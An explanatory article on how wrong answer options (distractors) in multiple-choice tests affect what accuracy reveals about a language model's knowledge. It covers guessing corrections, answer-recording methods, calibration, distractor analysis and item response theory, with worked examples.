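# What wrong answer options reveal about whether a language model knows an answer

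## What do the wrong options do in a multiple-choice question?

A multiple-choice question gives a problem and a short list of answers, one of which is right. Frederick Kelly devised the format in 1914 for a reading test in Kansas, and examiners adopted it widely because it makes marking fast. Researchers now use it to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) report in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* that multiple-choice questions make up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's published account of its model GPT-4.

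The usual score on a multiple-choice test is accuracy, the share of questions on which the model picks the right answer. Accuracy can be higher than the share of answers the model knows, because the model can also arrive at the right answer by ruling out the others. How easily it can do that depends on how well the wrong options are written.

Educational measurement, the field that studies how tests work, supplies the vocabulary. An item is one question together with its options. The stem is the question without the options, the key is the option that the author marks as correct, and the distractors are the options that are meant to be wrong. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, included a demonstration test whose opening item asks for the capital of Burkina Faso. The key is Ouagadougou. Frary set it beside Nouakchott, Douala and Cape Town,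 and listed Cape Town as a distractor that ought to be obviously wrong. The same stem can carry much weaker or much stronger distractors than his:

| Option | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bobo-Dioulasso | Bobo-Dioulasso |
| B | Tokyo | Bamako |
| C | Ouagadougou (key) | Ouagadougou (key) |
| D | Paris | Niamey |

Bobo-Dioulasso is the second-largest city in Burkina Faso, and Bamako and Niamey are the capitals of neighbouring Mali and Niger. In the weak version, someone who knows nothing about Burkina Faso can still rule out Tokyo and Paris, leaving two options. In the strong version, all four options are West African cities, and the same person cannot rule out any of them. A live option is one that a given examinee cannot rule out. Both versions list four options, but for this person the weak version has two live options and the strong version has four.

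Plausibility is the strength with which a distractor attracts examinees who do not know the answer. It is relative to a group: Bamako tempts a beginner and not a geography teacher. Benedetto, Taslimipoor and Buttery (2025), in *A Survey on Automated Distractor Evaluation in Multiple-Choice Tasks*, describe a good distractor as plausible but objectively wrong, and point out that examinees never select an obviously wrong one. Ludewig, Schwerter and McElvany (2023), in *The Features of Plausible but Incorrect Options*, set a stricter condition. For them a plausible distractor represents a common misconception, and an examinee can reject it only by using the knowledge that the test is about. Tokyo fails on both counts, since rejecting it takes no knowledge of Burkina Faso at all. (Testers can also measure plausibility afterwards, from counts of who chose what.)

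### Recording a model's answer

A person answers a multiple-choice question by marking an option, but with a language model the tester has to decide what counts as choosing one. There are two usual ways to do this.

One scoring method uses the model's probabilities. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The tester gives the model the question, the lettered options and a cue such as "Answer:", then records the probability of each letter as the next token. Suppose the model gives 0.45 to C, 0.30 to A, 0.03 to B and 0.02 to D, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens such as "The". The tester records C as the model's answer because it is the most probable letter. Many testers also rescale the four probabilities to add up to one, which turns the 0.45 into 0.56. This method gives a probability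 for every wrong option as well as the right one.

The other way is to let the model write its answer and have a program extract the letter from the text. Testers often have no alternative. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), for instance, ranked options by probability for models with downloadable weights, but used generated text for closed models, whose probabilities were not available.

The two records can differ for the same model on the same item. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, traced part of the mismatch to how chat models open a reply. The first token may be "Sure" or the start of a refusal, and the letter probabilities at that position are then a poor guide to the answer that follows. The gap was large for some models of that period. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Google's Gemma-7b-Inst scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer on MMLU, a benchmark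 covering 57 subjects, while Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 scored about 53% either way. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the first token comes before that reasoning.

Another problem with written answers is that the program that extracts the chosen letter can fail. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found this failure in their own software. Five small models scored between 0.705 and 0.897 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, their scores fell to between 0.098 and 0.198, because the program looked for the letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line. Changing only the extraction rule recovered most of the loss.

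Even the choice between two probability methods can reverse a finding. Cloze scoring leaves out the letters and compares the probabilities of the options' full text. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on 2,000 items before and after compressing it to 4-bit precision. Compression raised accuracy by 9.8 points under one form of cloze scoring and lowered it by 13.6 points under lettered scoring. Readers therefore need to know the recording method before they can judge what an accuracy figure implies about knowledge.

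### From accuracy to knowledge

Let K be the share of items whose answer the model knows, and let m be the number of live options on each of the others. The model gets every known item right. On the remaining share, 1 − K, it picks at random among m live options, of which one is the key, and so succeeds 1/m of the time. Adding the two parts gives

accuracy = K + (1 − K)/m.

A model that knows 40% of the answers has to guess on the other 60%. With strong distractors, it guesses among all four options, and its expected accuracy is 0.40 + 0.60/4 = 0.55. With distractors like Tokyo and Paris, it can rule out two options, and its expected accuracy is 0.40 + 0.60/2 = 0.70. The model knows the same amount in both cases, so the 15-point difference comes entirely from the distractors.

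Examiners have long tried to take the guessing back out. The standard correction, which Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace to Holzinger in 1924, awards one point for a right answer and subtracts 1/(k − 1) for a wrong one, where k is the number of printed options. Somebody who guesses blindly on four-option items gets one right for every three wrong, and ends on zero. If the examinee answers everything, the corrected score as a share of all items is

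(accuracy − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k).

For the strong test, the formula gives (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.40, which is the true K. For the weak test, it gives (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60, which is 50% too high because the formula uses k where it should use m. Replacing k = 4 with m = 2 gives the correct value, (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40. However, m can't be counted from the question as k can, because it depends on the examinee.

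Testing specialists already know this. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that examinees either know or guess at random "usually totally implausible". Frary considered "correction for guessing" a misnomer and gave an example of how it fails. An examinee who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option items, but can eliminate one distractor on each, should get 5 right and 10 wrong by guessing. The corrected score is then 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points, rather than zero.

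The correction also adds no information when every item is answered, as is normal with language models, because it only stretches the scale and leaves the order of examinees unchanged. In *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods*, Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) simulated examinations with five-option items under three scoring rules, two of which subtract points for wrong answers. With equivalent pass marks, exactly the same examinees passed and failed under all three rules. The simulated examinees follow the equation above with m fixed at 5, which the researchers acknowledge leaves out informed guessing and the elimination of distractors.

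The equation is a simplification even with m in it, because live options are rarely equally attractive and m varies from item to item. It also leaves out false beliefs. A model with the false belief that the capital is Bobo-Dioulasso will choose A every time and do worse than a blind guesser. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) proves that misinformation always lowers the expected score below that of complete ignorance. If the model in the example held a false belief on 10% of the items and guessed among four options on 50%, its accuracy would be 0.40 + 0.50/4 = 0.525, and the correction would then understate K. A distractor can therefore lower a score by matching a misconception, or raise it by being absurd.

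### Four states behind one correct choice

A model that picks C in the strong version earns the same point however it reached the answer. It may have recalled the answer, meaning that it would have written "Ouagadougou" with no options in view. It may have recognised a name that it could not have produced. It may have eliminated the other options, knowing that Bamako is in Mali, that Niamey is in Niger and that Bobo-Dioulasso is not the seat of government, without knowing anything about Ouagadougou itself. Or it may have guessed correctly. Mixtures are common too. Partial knowledge, which rules out some options but does not single out the key, often narrows the list to two, and the model then guesses correctly between them.

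The difference between recall and recognition matters even when nobody guesses. Frary imagines a tester who dictates 100 words chosen at random from a list of 1,000. An examinee who spells 85 of them correctly can probably spell about 850 of the 1,000. If the tester turns the same words into multiple-choice items, scores tend to rise, partly because people recognise spellings that they cannot produce. Frary saw no theoretical basis for predicting the size of the rise, so only an experiment can measure it.

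Luck is the easiest of the four to deal with. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) puts the same question to a model repeatedly with altered answer choices. A model guessing blindly among five options has about a one in ten million chance of being right ten times out of ten. If only two options are plausible, the chance rises to about one in a thousand. Both figures assume that the ten answers are independent, but a model that leans towards the same unfamiliar name each time could pass without knowing anything about it. Repetition also doesn't distinguish recall from recognition or elimination.

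Whether a model "knows" an answer depends on the standard used. One natural standard is that the model produces the answer unaided, which leaves little room for luck and none for eliminating options. Multiple choice does not test this directly. As *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains, it tests whether a model can tell a correct answer from the particular wrong ones listed, and Balepur and colleagues regard generating answers and validating them as separate skills. Another standard is that the model rejects the most plausible wrong answers. A model can meet either standard without meeting the other. Asked for the capital of Burkina Faso, one model might write "Ouagadougou" from word association alone, then switch to Bobo-Dioulasso when it sees that option. Another might reject every wrong option but never produce the name unprompted.

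The second standard has a limit, since a rival option can be so strong that it is no longer clearly false. Ludewig and colleagues give the example of a vocabulary question that asks for the best synonym of "king". The correct answer is "monarch", but able pupils may choose "crown" because it also stands for the king in a phrase like "property of the crown". Their error, if it is one, is weak evidence about the size of their vocabulary.

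### Scoring partial knowledge

A single letter leaves out most of what an examinee believes about an item. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued in 1965 that testers could and should detect partial knowledge, and proposed that examinees assign a probability to every option. The scoring rule must then give examinees their best expected score when they report their true beliefs. The Brier score does this. It adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth, counting the key as 1 and each distractor as 0, so lower scores are better. Complete certainty in the key scores 0, and complete certainty in a distractor scores 2. An examinee who has narrowed the item to two options and gives each 0.5 scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and one with no idea, who gives all four options 0.25, scores 0.75. If the examinee who is torn between two options instead gives one of them a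 probability of 1, they will score 0 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages 1 and is worse than the 0.50 for an honest report.

Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo (1997) noted in *A Comparative Study of Measures of Partial Knowledge in Multiple-Choice Tests* that such schemes require new instructions and scoring rules, which may help explain why plain accuracy has survived. The schemes are easy to try on models, and *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied several to 31 of them, including probability scoring and elimination scoring. In elimination scoring, the model lists the options it thinks are wrong and earns the share of distractors it has removed, or nothing if it removes the correct answer. Both schemes changed the ranking of the models more than rewording the ordinary instructions did, so they measure something that accuracy misses. Partial knowledge may be only part of what they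 measure. Weaker models were more likely to contradict themselves, for example by eliminating the option they had chosen under ordinary scoring, so a low elimination score can reflect inconsistency as well as ignorance.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, the probability it attaches to its answers, matches the share of those answers that are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect. To compute it, the tester sorts answers into groups of similar confidence (often ten equal bands from 0 to 1), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size.

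Suppose the earlier model, which knows 40 answers out of 100, states a confidence of 1.0 on those 40 and 0.5 on the other 60. With two plausible options per question, it gets 30 of the 60 right. Confidence equals accuracy in both groups, so the expected calibration error is 0. If strong distractors replace the absurd ones and the model's stated confidence doesn't change, it gets 15 of the 60 right. Its accuracy on those questions is then 0.25 against a confidence of 0.5, and the error becomes 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

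A low expected calibration error does not by itself show that a model's confidence is useful. A model that is right 55% of the time and states 55% confidence on every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Abbas and colleagues therefore also report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The value also depends on whether the confidence is the probability of the chosen letter or a number that the model states, and the two may differ widely. On MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with ten options per item, Karmakar and Chatterjee measured both for Mistral-7B, a small model that answered 27.5% of the items correctly. Its expected calibration error was 0.125 by letter probability and 0.707 by stated confidence.

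## How can one tell whether a wrong option works?

An item writer can only guess which distractors will tempt people. Once a group of examinees has answered, testers can check by looking at who chose which option, a method called distractor analysis. A distractor works if a fair number of examinees choose it and those who choose it tend to know less than those who don't.

### Counting the choices

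A tester first checks what share of examinees chose each option. By a common rule of thumb, a distractor (a wrong option) is not working if fewer than 5% choose it. Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed applied this rule to nursing examinations in Hong Kong in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions* (2009). In their smallest classes, which had 73 students, one student's choice could decide the result, since a distractor chosen by three students (4.1%) failed and a fourth (5.5%) would have made it pass.

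The 5% rule needs an exception for very easy items. Three distractors can each reach 5% only if at least 15% of examinees answer wrongly. When 90% of a class gets an item right, at least one distractor must fall below 5% because most of the class knew the answer, even if all three are well written.

### Comparing high and low scorers

A distractor can also pass the 5% rule because the strongest students choose it, in which case the item is probably faulty. Testers therefore check how each choice relates to examinees' scores on the remaining items. They leave out the item itself because anyone who picks a distractor loses a point on it, which would slightly lower their total even if the choice were random.

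Suppose that 200 people take an astronomy test, and that one item asks which planet has the most known moons. The author wrote it in 2018 and marked Jupiter as the key. The tester ranks the examinees by their score on the other items and splits them into halves of 100. The numbers are invented:

| Option | Top half | Bottom half | Share of all | Correlation with being in the top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
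| Jupiter (marked key) | 30 | 38 | 34% | −0.08 |
| Saturn | 62 | 24 | 43% | +0.38 |
| Uranus | 6 | 34 | 20% | −0.35 |
| Mercury | 2 | 4 | 3% | −0.06 |

The simplest comparison subtracts the percentage of the bottom half that chose an option from the percentage of the top half that did. Uranus attracted 6% of the top half and 34% of the bottom half, a difference of −28 points. Martinková, Netík and Hladká (2024), in *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive ShinyItemAnalysis Modules*, call this the upper–lower index and suggest comparing the top and bottom thirds, while Tarrant and her co-workers used the top and bottom 27%. Both approaches leave out the middle, which makes the difference larger but discards data.

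The last column uses everyone. It gives the correlation between choosing an option (1 if chosen, 0 if not) and the score, which is

r = (M₁ − M₀)/s × √(p(1 − p)).

Here M₁ is the average score of those who chose the option, M₀ the average score of everybody else, s the standard deviation of all the scores, and p the share who chose it. Testers normally use each person's score on the remaining items. To simplify the arithmetic, the table uses 1 for everyone in the top half and 0 for everyone in the bottom half, so s is 0.5. Of the 86 people who chose Saturn, 62 were in the top half, so M₁ is 0.721. Of the 114 who didn't, 38 were in the top half, so M₀ is 0.333. With p = 0.43, the correlation is 0.388/0.5 × 0.495, or 0.38.

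Uranus is a working distractor because a fifth of the examinees chose it, and most of them did badly on the rest of the test. Mercury, which has no moons, does not work as a distractor because only 3% chose it, and the item is too hard for the exception to apply. Mercury's correlation means little, since it would have been only −0.18 even if all six examinees who chose it had been in the bottom half.

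The examinees who know the most astronomy prefer Saturn and avoid Jupiter, the marked key. Jupiter's correlation should be clearly positive but is slightly negative. Together, these two signs suggest that the key is wrong. Here it is out of date, because astronomers have since found many more moons around Saturn. If the tester marks Saturn as correct, Jupiter becomes a popular distractor that separates strong from weak examinees only slightly.

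A distractor can be more popular than the key even when the item works well. *Distractor Functioning in Modified Items for Test Accessibility* (Rodriguez, 2014) describes a mathematics item on which 41% of pupils chose a distractor and 40% chose the key. Choosing the distractor correlated with the total score at −0.26, and choosing the key at +0.49, so the item separated stronger pupils from weaker ones well, and the popular wrong answer was a common mistake among the weaker pupils.

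A suspicious pattern also doesn't prove that the key is wrong. The item may have two defensible answers, like the vocabulary question where able pupils chose "crown" for "king", or it may be badly conceived. Rodriguez describes a reading item about what a word would mean if the stress fell on a different syllable. Only 18% of pupils got it right, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and success on it was almost unrelated to the rest of the score. Testers can use the statistics to choose which items to reread, but someone still has to work out the right answer.

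### Plotting choices against scores

A single correlation can hide a nonlinear pattern. If the weakest examinees guess, the middling ones share a misconception and the strongest know the answer, a distractor that matches the misconception will be most popular in the middle of the score range, and its correlation may be close to zero. A distractor plot shows such patterns by drawing a line for each option, with the score on the horizontal axis and the share of examinees at that score who chose the option on the vertical axis. The key's line should rise, and a working distractor's line should fall, at least towards the upper end.

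Dexterities, a blog about the testing software dexter, explains how to draw the lines without assuming any particular shape. The program estimates how scores are distributed among all examinees, and again among those who chose a given option. Bayes' rule then gives

P(option | score) = P(option) × f(score | option)/f(score),

where f stands for those two distributions. One of the blog's plots has two distractors that nobody chose. For weaker examinees the item had become a coin flip between the key and the one remaining distractor, which is the case m = 2 in the guessing equation. In another, a distractor peaks in the middle. With a wrong key, the line for the supposedly correct answer would slope downwards.

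Such plots usually require at least 200 examinees, according to Tarrant and her co-workers. The dexter program shades the lowest and highest 5% of scores because too few people have those scores for the lines to be stable. Item response theory replaces these free-form lines with curves that follow a set equation. The classical figures also apply only to the group of examinees they were calculated from.

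### How many wrong options work for people

Most examinations contain many distractors that don't work. The Hong Kong tests had 514 items with four options each, written by teaching staff. Tarrant and her co-workers counted a distractor as working only if at least 5% of students chose it and it attracted more low scorers than high scorers. Of the 1,542 distractors, 52% passed and 10% were never chosen. Kilgour and Tayyaba (2015), in *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams*, applied only the 5% rule to 480 five-option items from medical examinations at Cardiff University. On average, 1.82 of the four distractors in each item worked.

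| Working distractors per item | Hong Kong nursing (four options) | Cardiff medicine (five options) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3% | 14.2% |
| One | 34.8% | 26.5% |
| Two | 39.1% | 33.1% |
| Three | 13.8% | 19.2% |
| Four | – | 7.1% |

Professional test writers do not seem to be much better at writing distractors that work. Haladyna and Downing (1993), in *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?*, studied established testing programmes. In a 200-item examination for American physicians, as Kilgour and Tayyaba report, no item had four working distractors and only 8.4% had three. Haladyna and Downing concluded that three options may be a natural limit for item writers in most circumstances.

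If the extra options do so little, examiners could leave them out. Rodriguez's 2005 meta-analysis pooled 27 articles and found that three options are best in most settings. Going from four options to three raised the share of correct answers by about 4.4 percentage points on average and slightly improved the items' discrimination. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) quotes his reasoning, which is partly practical, since a writer can usually find only two plausible distractors. Shorter items also leave time for more questions.

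Some of the evidence depends on what researchers assume students would choose if an option were removed. Kilgour and Tayyaba simulated a shorter test by deleting the least popular distractors from existing records. They assumed that the students who had chosen those distractors were guessing, so they reassigned these students at random to the remaining options. Cutting five options to three raised the average mark from 68% to 71% and left reliability, the consistency of the scores, at 0.81. A Swiss study they cite instead assumed that all such students would have chosen the correct answer, and its estimate of reliability fell markedly.

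Rodriguez's 2014 experiment used items that had actually been shortened, with 755 eighth-grade pupils in four American states. His team removed the weakest distractor from 78 reading and mathematics items. More than 70% of the remaining distractors then separated weak pupils from strong ones better, although the items as a whole did so slightly less well. The team had also simplified the wording of many questions, so these changes cannot be attributed entirely to removing the distractors.

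The argument for three options is about ranking people reliably, and it applies poorly to measuring how much they know. By the guessing equation, cutting four live options to three raises accuracy by (1 − K)/12. For examinees who know half the answers (K = 0.5), the rise is 4.2 percentage points, close to the average that Rodriguez found. This rise hardly matters to an examiner who adjusts the pass mark, but anyone who uses accuracy to measure knowledge would have to correct for it.

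### When the examinees are language models

Distractor analysis assumes many examinees who answer independently. Tests of language models have many items, often thousands, but few examinees. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) tested 18 models, a large number for such work. If each model gives one answer per item, a single model is 5.6% of the group, so any distractor that even one model chooses passes the 5% rule. The 18 models also came from only four families. If all the models in a family gave the same answer, there would in effect be four examinees.

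Models may also score low for reasons unrelated to the subject. Some small models, for example, favour a particular letter. Suppose that five of 18 models nearly always answer A, and that option A is an absurd distractor. It would attract about 28% of the group, nearly all of them low scorers, and would appear to work well by the classical measures. To reduce this problem, Säuberli and his co-workers gave each model every item four times, with each option appearing once in each position, and averaged the results.

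They also used the letter probabilities, treating one model's probabilities as the shares of a class that chose each option. A model that puts 0.60 on the key and 0.30 on one distractor then stands for a class in which 60% chose the key and 30% chose that distractor. The fairness of this comparison depends on whether models tend to choose the same wrong options as people do.

### Do models fall for the same options as students?

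Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 four-option questions with data on how many students had chosen each option. They tested Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). When a model answered by letter and was wrong, it picked the wrong option students had chosen most often 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three wrong options. The smallest Qwen model got 1,781 questions wrong and the largest only 435, yet their rates of picking that option were fairly close, at 52% and 59%.

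Liu and colleagues' alignment score also looks more impressive than it is. It divides the share of students who chose the model's distractor by the share who chose the most popular distractor, so 1 is a perfect match. Models scored between 0.73 and 0.80 by letter. But in the example the paper uses to explain the score, three distractors attract 30%, 20% and 15% of students, and a model picking among them at random would average 0.72.

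Säuberli's team reached a more pessimistic conclusion from 1,053 items, some from an American national assessment in reading, history and economics and the rest from Cambridge reading tests for learners of English. They first flattened each model's probabilities, because large models put nearly all their probability on one option, while students' answers are more spread out. They tuned the amount of flattening on the same student data they used for the comparison, which gave the models the best possible chance of matching the students.

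The measure was Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose that 60% of students choose the key, 30% choose one distractor and 5% choose each of the other two. A forecast that puts 0.60 on the key and spreads the rest evenly has a divergence of about 0.15. If the forecast keeps 0.60 on the key but puts the 0.30 on the wrong distractor, the divergence rises to about 0.45. Favouring one distractor therefore improves forecasts only if it is usually the one that most of the mistaken students choose.

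Säuberli's team used an even forecast as a baseline, which gave the key the same probability on every item and used no information about the distractors. Only a few very large models beat it by a statistically significant margin, and only on the easiest Cambridge reading tests. On one item from the American assessment, many students wrongly chose option A, but a small Qwen model gave it almost no probability.

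The two results are compatible because the tests differ in difficulty. Liu's team compared wrong answers only on items the model got wrong, where it had only to beat a one-in-three guess. Säuberli and colleagues included all items, and a model that is sure of the correct answer may not rank the wrong options in a meaningful way. When Liu's team used the probabilities of all the distractors, they too found only a modest relationship with students' choices, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.37. A relationship of that strength can be clear over hundreds of errors and still predict students' choices poorly on any one item.

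The results also depend on how answers are recorded. When Liu's team compared the probability of each option's full text instead of its letter, the correlations fell to between 0.13 and 0.18, and wrong answers matched the one students chose most often only 39% to 44% of the time. They suggest that lettered questions let a model weigh the options against one another, as students do. Shared habits in choosing letters are another possible cause, since Liu's team don't describe reordering the options, as Säuberli's team did. The two studies also cover different subjects, as mathematics, biology and physics make up most of Liu's questions but none of Säuberli's.

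Testers therefore can't rely on student data to show that a distractor works on models. An option that tempts 30% of a class may not tempt a model, and the reverse can happen too. The mismatch also affects developers who try out new questions on models instead of pupils. Benedetto and colleagues found that researchers' methods for judging machine-written distractors sometimes don't match how distractors perform in real examinations. Both 2025 studies used open models that are now well behind the best, and stronger models make fewer errors to analyse.

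### Errors that models share

Säuberli's team correlated the probabilities that different models gave to the correct answer across items, and found much closer agreement among models than between models and students. Models of similar size from different families tended to be more alike than models of different sizes, so picking one model from each family would not make the examinees independent. However, these correlations cover only the correct answer, and two models that give it the same probability can still lean towards different distractors.

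Liu's figures can be used to estimate roughly how often two models would make the same mistake if they shared only a tendency to choose the options that tempt students. When the largest Qwen model answered wrongly, it chose the students' first, second and third most popular distractors 59%, 25% and 16% of the time. For the largest Llama model, the figures were 54%, 31% and 15%. If the two models chose independently in those proportions on items that both got wrong, they would pick the same distractor about 0.59 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.31 + 0.16 × 0.15 = 42% of the time, compared with 33% if they chose at random. Agreement well above 42% would suggest another shared cause, such as training on the same text.

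Shared errors distort the counts, since ten models that learned the same mistake from the same web pages make a distractor look ten times as tempting as one model would. They do more harm to the search for wrong keys, which relies on strong models having reached their answers independently. If most of the strong models in a group had learned about Jupiter's moons from pages written before 2019, they would choose Jupiter, the marked key. The key would then have a clear positive correlation with total score, and Saturn, the correct answer, would look like a distractor that attracts only weak models. The tester would find the error only by checking the key against a current source.

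## Does the choice of wrong answer show how much a model knows?

Item response theory uses the answers of many examinees to estimate one number for each examinee, the ability θ, and a few numbers for each item. An equation combines these numbers to give the probability of each response. The simplest equations use only whether an answer was right. Others give each wrong option its own curve, which relates ability to the probability of choosing that option, so two examinees who miss the same item can get different ability estimates because they chose different wrong options.

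### The chance of a right answer

Ability has no natural unit, so testers usually set its average among the examinees to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. The two-parameter curve then gives the probability of a right answer as

P(θ) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The difficulty b is the ability at which an examinee has an even chance of success, and the discrimination a sets how steeply the curve rises at that point. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, the probability is 0.18 at θ = −1, 0.50 at θ = 0 and 0.82 at θ = 1. For still weaker examinees it falls towards zero. That suits an open question, but somebody who knows nothing about a multiple-choice item can still guess. The three-parameter curve therefore adds a floor, g:

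P(θ) = g + (1 − g)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

This is the guessing equation, K + (1 − K)/m, in another form. The two-parameter curve replaces K, the share of answers known, and g replaces 1/m, the chance of a lucky guess. The floor, g, therefore depends on the distractors. For the question about Burkina Faso, g is about 0.25 when all four options are West African cities and about 0.5 when two of them are Tokyo and Paris. It can fall below 0.25 if a distractor reflects a common misconception.

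By raising the floor, absurd distractors raise scores and also make each answer weaker evidence of an examinee's ability. The usual measure of this evidence is Fisher information, which adds up over items. The standard error of an examinee's estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. For the two-parameter curve, the information in one answer is a²P(1 − P), which is 0.56 for the item above at θ = 0. A floor of 0.25 cuts this to 0.34, and a floor of 0.5 cuts it to 0.19. On a test of 25 such items, the standard error would grow from 0.27 to 0.34 and then to 0.46, making examinees harder to tell apart.

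The three-parameter curve gives every examinee the same floor, although better examinees can usually rule out more options. *The Nedelsky model for multiple choice items* (2003) instead models examinees as discarding the options they recognise as wrong and guessing at random among the rest. Suppose an examinee never discards the correct answer and recognises each of three wrong options with probability q, independently of the others. Their chance of answering correctly is then (1 + q + q² + q³)/4, which is 0.25 when q is 0, 0.47 when q is 0.5, and 1 when q is 1.

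The four-parameter curve adds a ceiling, u, for items that even the best examinees sometimes miss:

P(θ) = g + (u − g)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

In *Same Test, Better Scores*, Storme, Myszkowski and colleagues (2019) interpret a low ceiling in human tests as a sign of inattention. With language models, it can also be a sign that the answer key is wrong. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted the four-parameter curve to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Their examinees were only 12 language models, so they estimated each item's four parameters from 12 right-or-wrong results. Few items had a difficulty above 1.0, while the strongest models had abilities well above 3.0. Items that easy give little information about strong models. With a = 1.5 and no floor, an item two units below an examinee's ability gives less than a fifth of its maximum information.

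### A curve for every option

All of these curves treat one wrong answer like another. Bock (1972), in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability*, proposed the nominal response model, which gives each option two numbers of its own. The probability of choosing option k is proportional to exp(a_k θ + c_k), so that

P(k | θ) = exp(a_k θ + c_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j θ + c_j),

where the sum runs over all the options of the item. The intercept c_k sets how attractive the option is to an examinee of average ability, and the slope a_k sets how its attraction changes as ability rises. Only the differences between options matter, so by convention the slopes of an item add up to zero, and so do the intercepts. With just two options, the equation reduces to the two-parameter curve.

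Take a three-option version of the Burkina Faso item, with invented numbers. Ouagadougou, the key, has slope 1 and intercept 0. Bobo-Dioulasso has slope 0 and intercept 0.5, and Bamako has slope −1 and intercept −0.5. At θ = −1, the exponents are −1, 0.5 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 0.37, 1.65 and 1.65, and dividing each by their sum gives the second row of this table:

| Ability θ | Ouagadougou (key) | Bobo-Dioulasso | Bamako |
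|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

Examinees with ability below −1 mostly choose Bamako, those between −1 and 0.5 mostly choose Bobo-Dioulasso, and those above 0.5 mostly choose the correct answer, Ouagadougou. The share choosing Bobo-Dioulasso rises and then falls as ability increases, even though its slope is zero, because its main alternative is Bamako at low ability and Ouagadougou at high ability. *A Definition of a Heywood Case in Item Response Theory* warns that the numbers in Bock's equation are notoriously hard to interpret directly, and recommends looking at the probabilities instead.

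The table shows what a tester can learn from a wrong answer. Suppose that an examinee is equally likely to have an ability of −1 or 1. If the tester knows only that the answer was wrong, the chance that the examinee's ability is 1 falls from 50% to 31%. If the tester knows which wrong answer the examinee chose, the chance is 44% for Bobo-Dioulasso and 10% for Bamako. Choosing Bamako is therefore much stronger evidence of low ability than choosing Bobo-Dioulasso.

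Bock's equation doesn't account for guessing, which is an obvious fault for multiple-choice tests. As ability falls, the probability of choosing the correct answer drops to zero and the probability of choosing Bamako rises to one, as if the least informed people were the most certain of their answer. Thissen and Steinberg's 1984 multiple-choice model fixes this by adding a hidden state of not knowing. Examinees in that state guess, and the model spreads their guesses over the printed options.

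Suh and Bolt (2010), in *Nested Logit Models for Multiple-Choice Item Response Data*, model the answer in two stages. An ordinary two-, three- or four-parameter curve gives the probability of a right answer, and Bock's equation then divides the remaining probability among the distractors. This fits a person who tries to work out the answer first and compares the options only after failing. Under Bock's equation alone, deleting Bamako from the item would raise the chance of a right answer at θ = −1 from 0.10 to 0.18, whereas in the nested model it would raise only the probabilities of the other distractors.

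### What the wrong option adds

In Bock's equation, the information in an answer equals the variance of the slopes, weighted by the probability of choosing each option. That variance has two parts. One comes from the difference between the key and the wrong options as a group, and the other from differences among the wrong options:

I(θ) = P(1 − P)(a_key − ā)² + (1 − P) × Var(a given wrong).

Here P is the probability of a right answer and ā is the average slope of the wrong options, weighted by how often examinees at that ability choose them. A tester who records only whether each answer is right gets the first term, and also recording which wrong option the examinee chose adds the second.

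At θ = −1, wrong answers are split evenly between options with a slope of 0 and options with a slope of −1, so the variance of their slopes is 0.25. The second term is 0.90 × 0.25, or 0.22, and the first is 0.10 × 0.90 × 1.5², or 0.20, so recording which wrong answer the model chose slightly more than doubles the information. At θ = 1, only 41% of answers are wrong, and 88% of those are Bobo-Dioulasso. The variance falls to 0.105 and the second term to 0.04, while the first term is 0.30.

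| Ability θ | Information from right or wrong | Added by the choice of distractor |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

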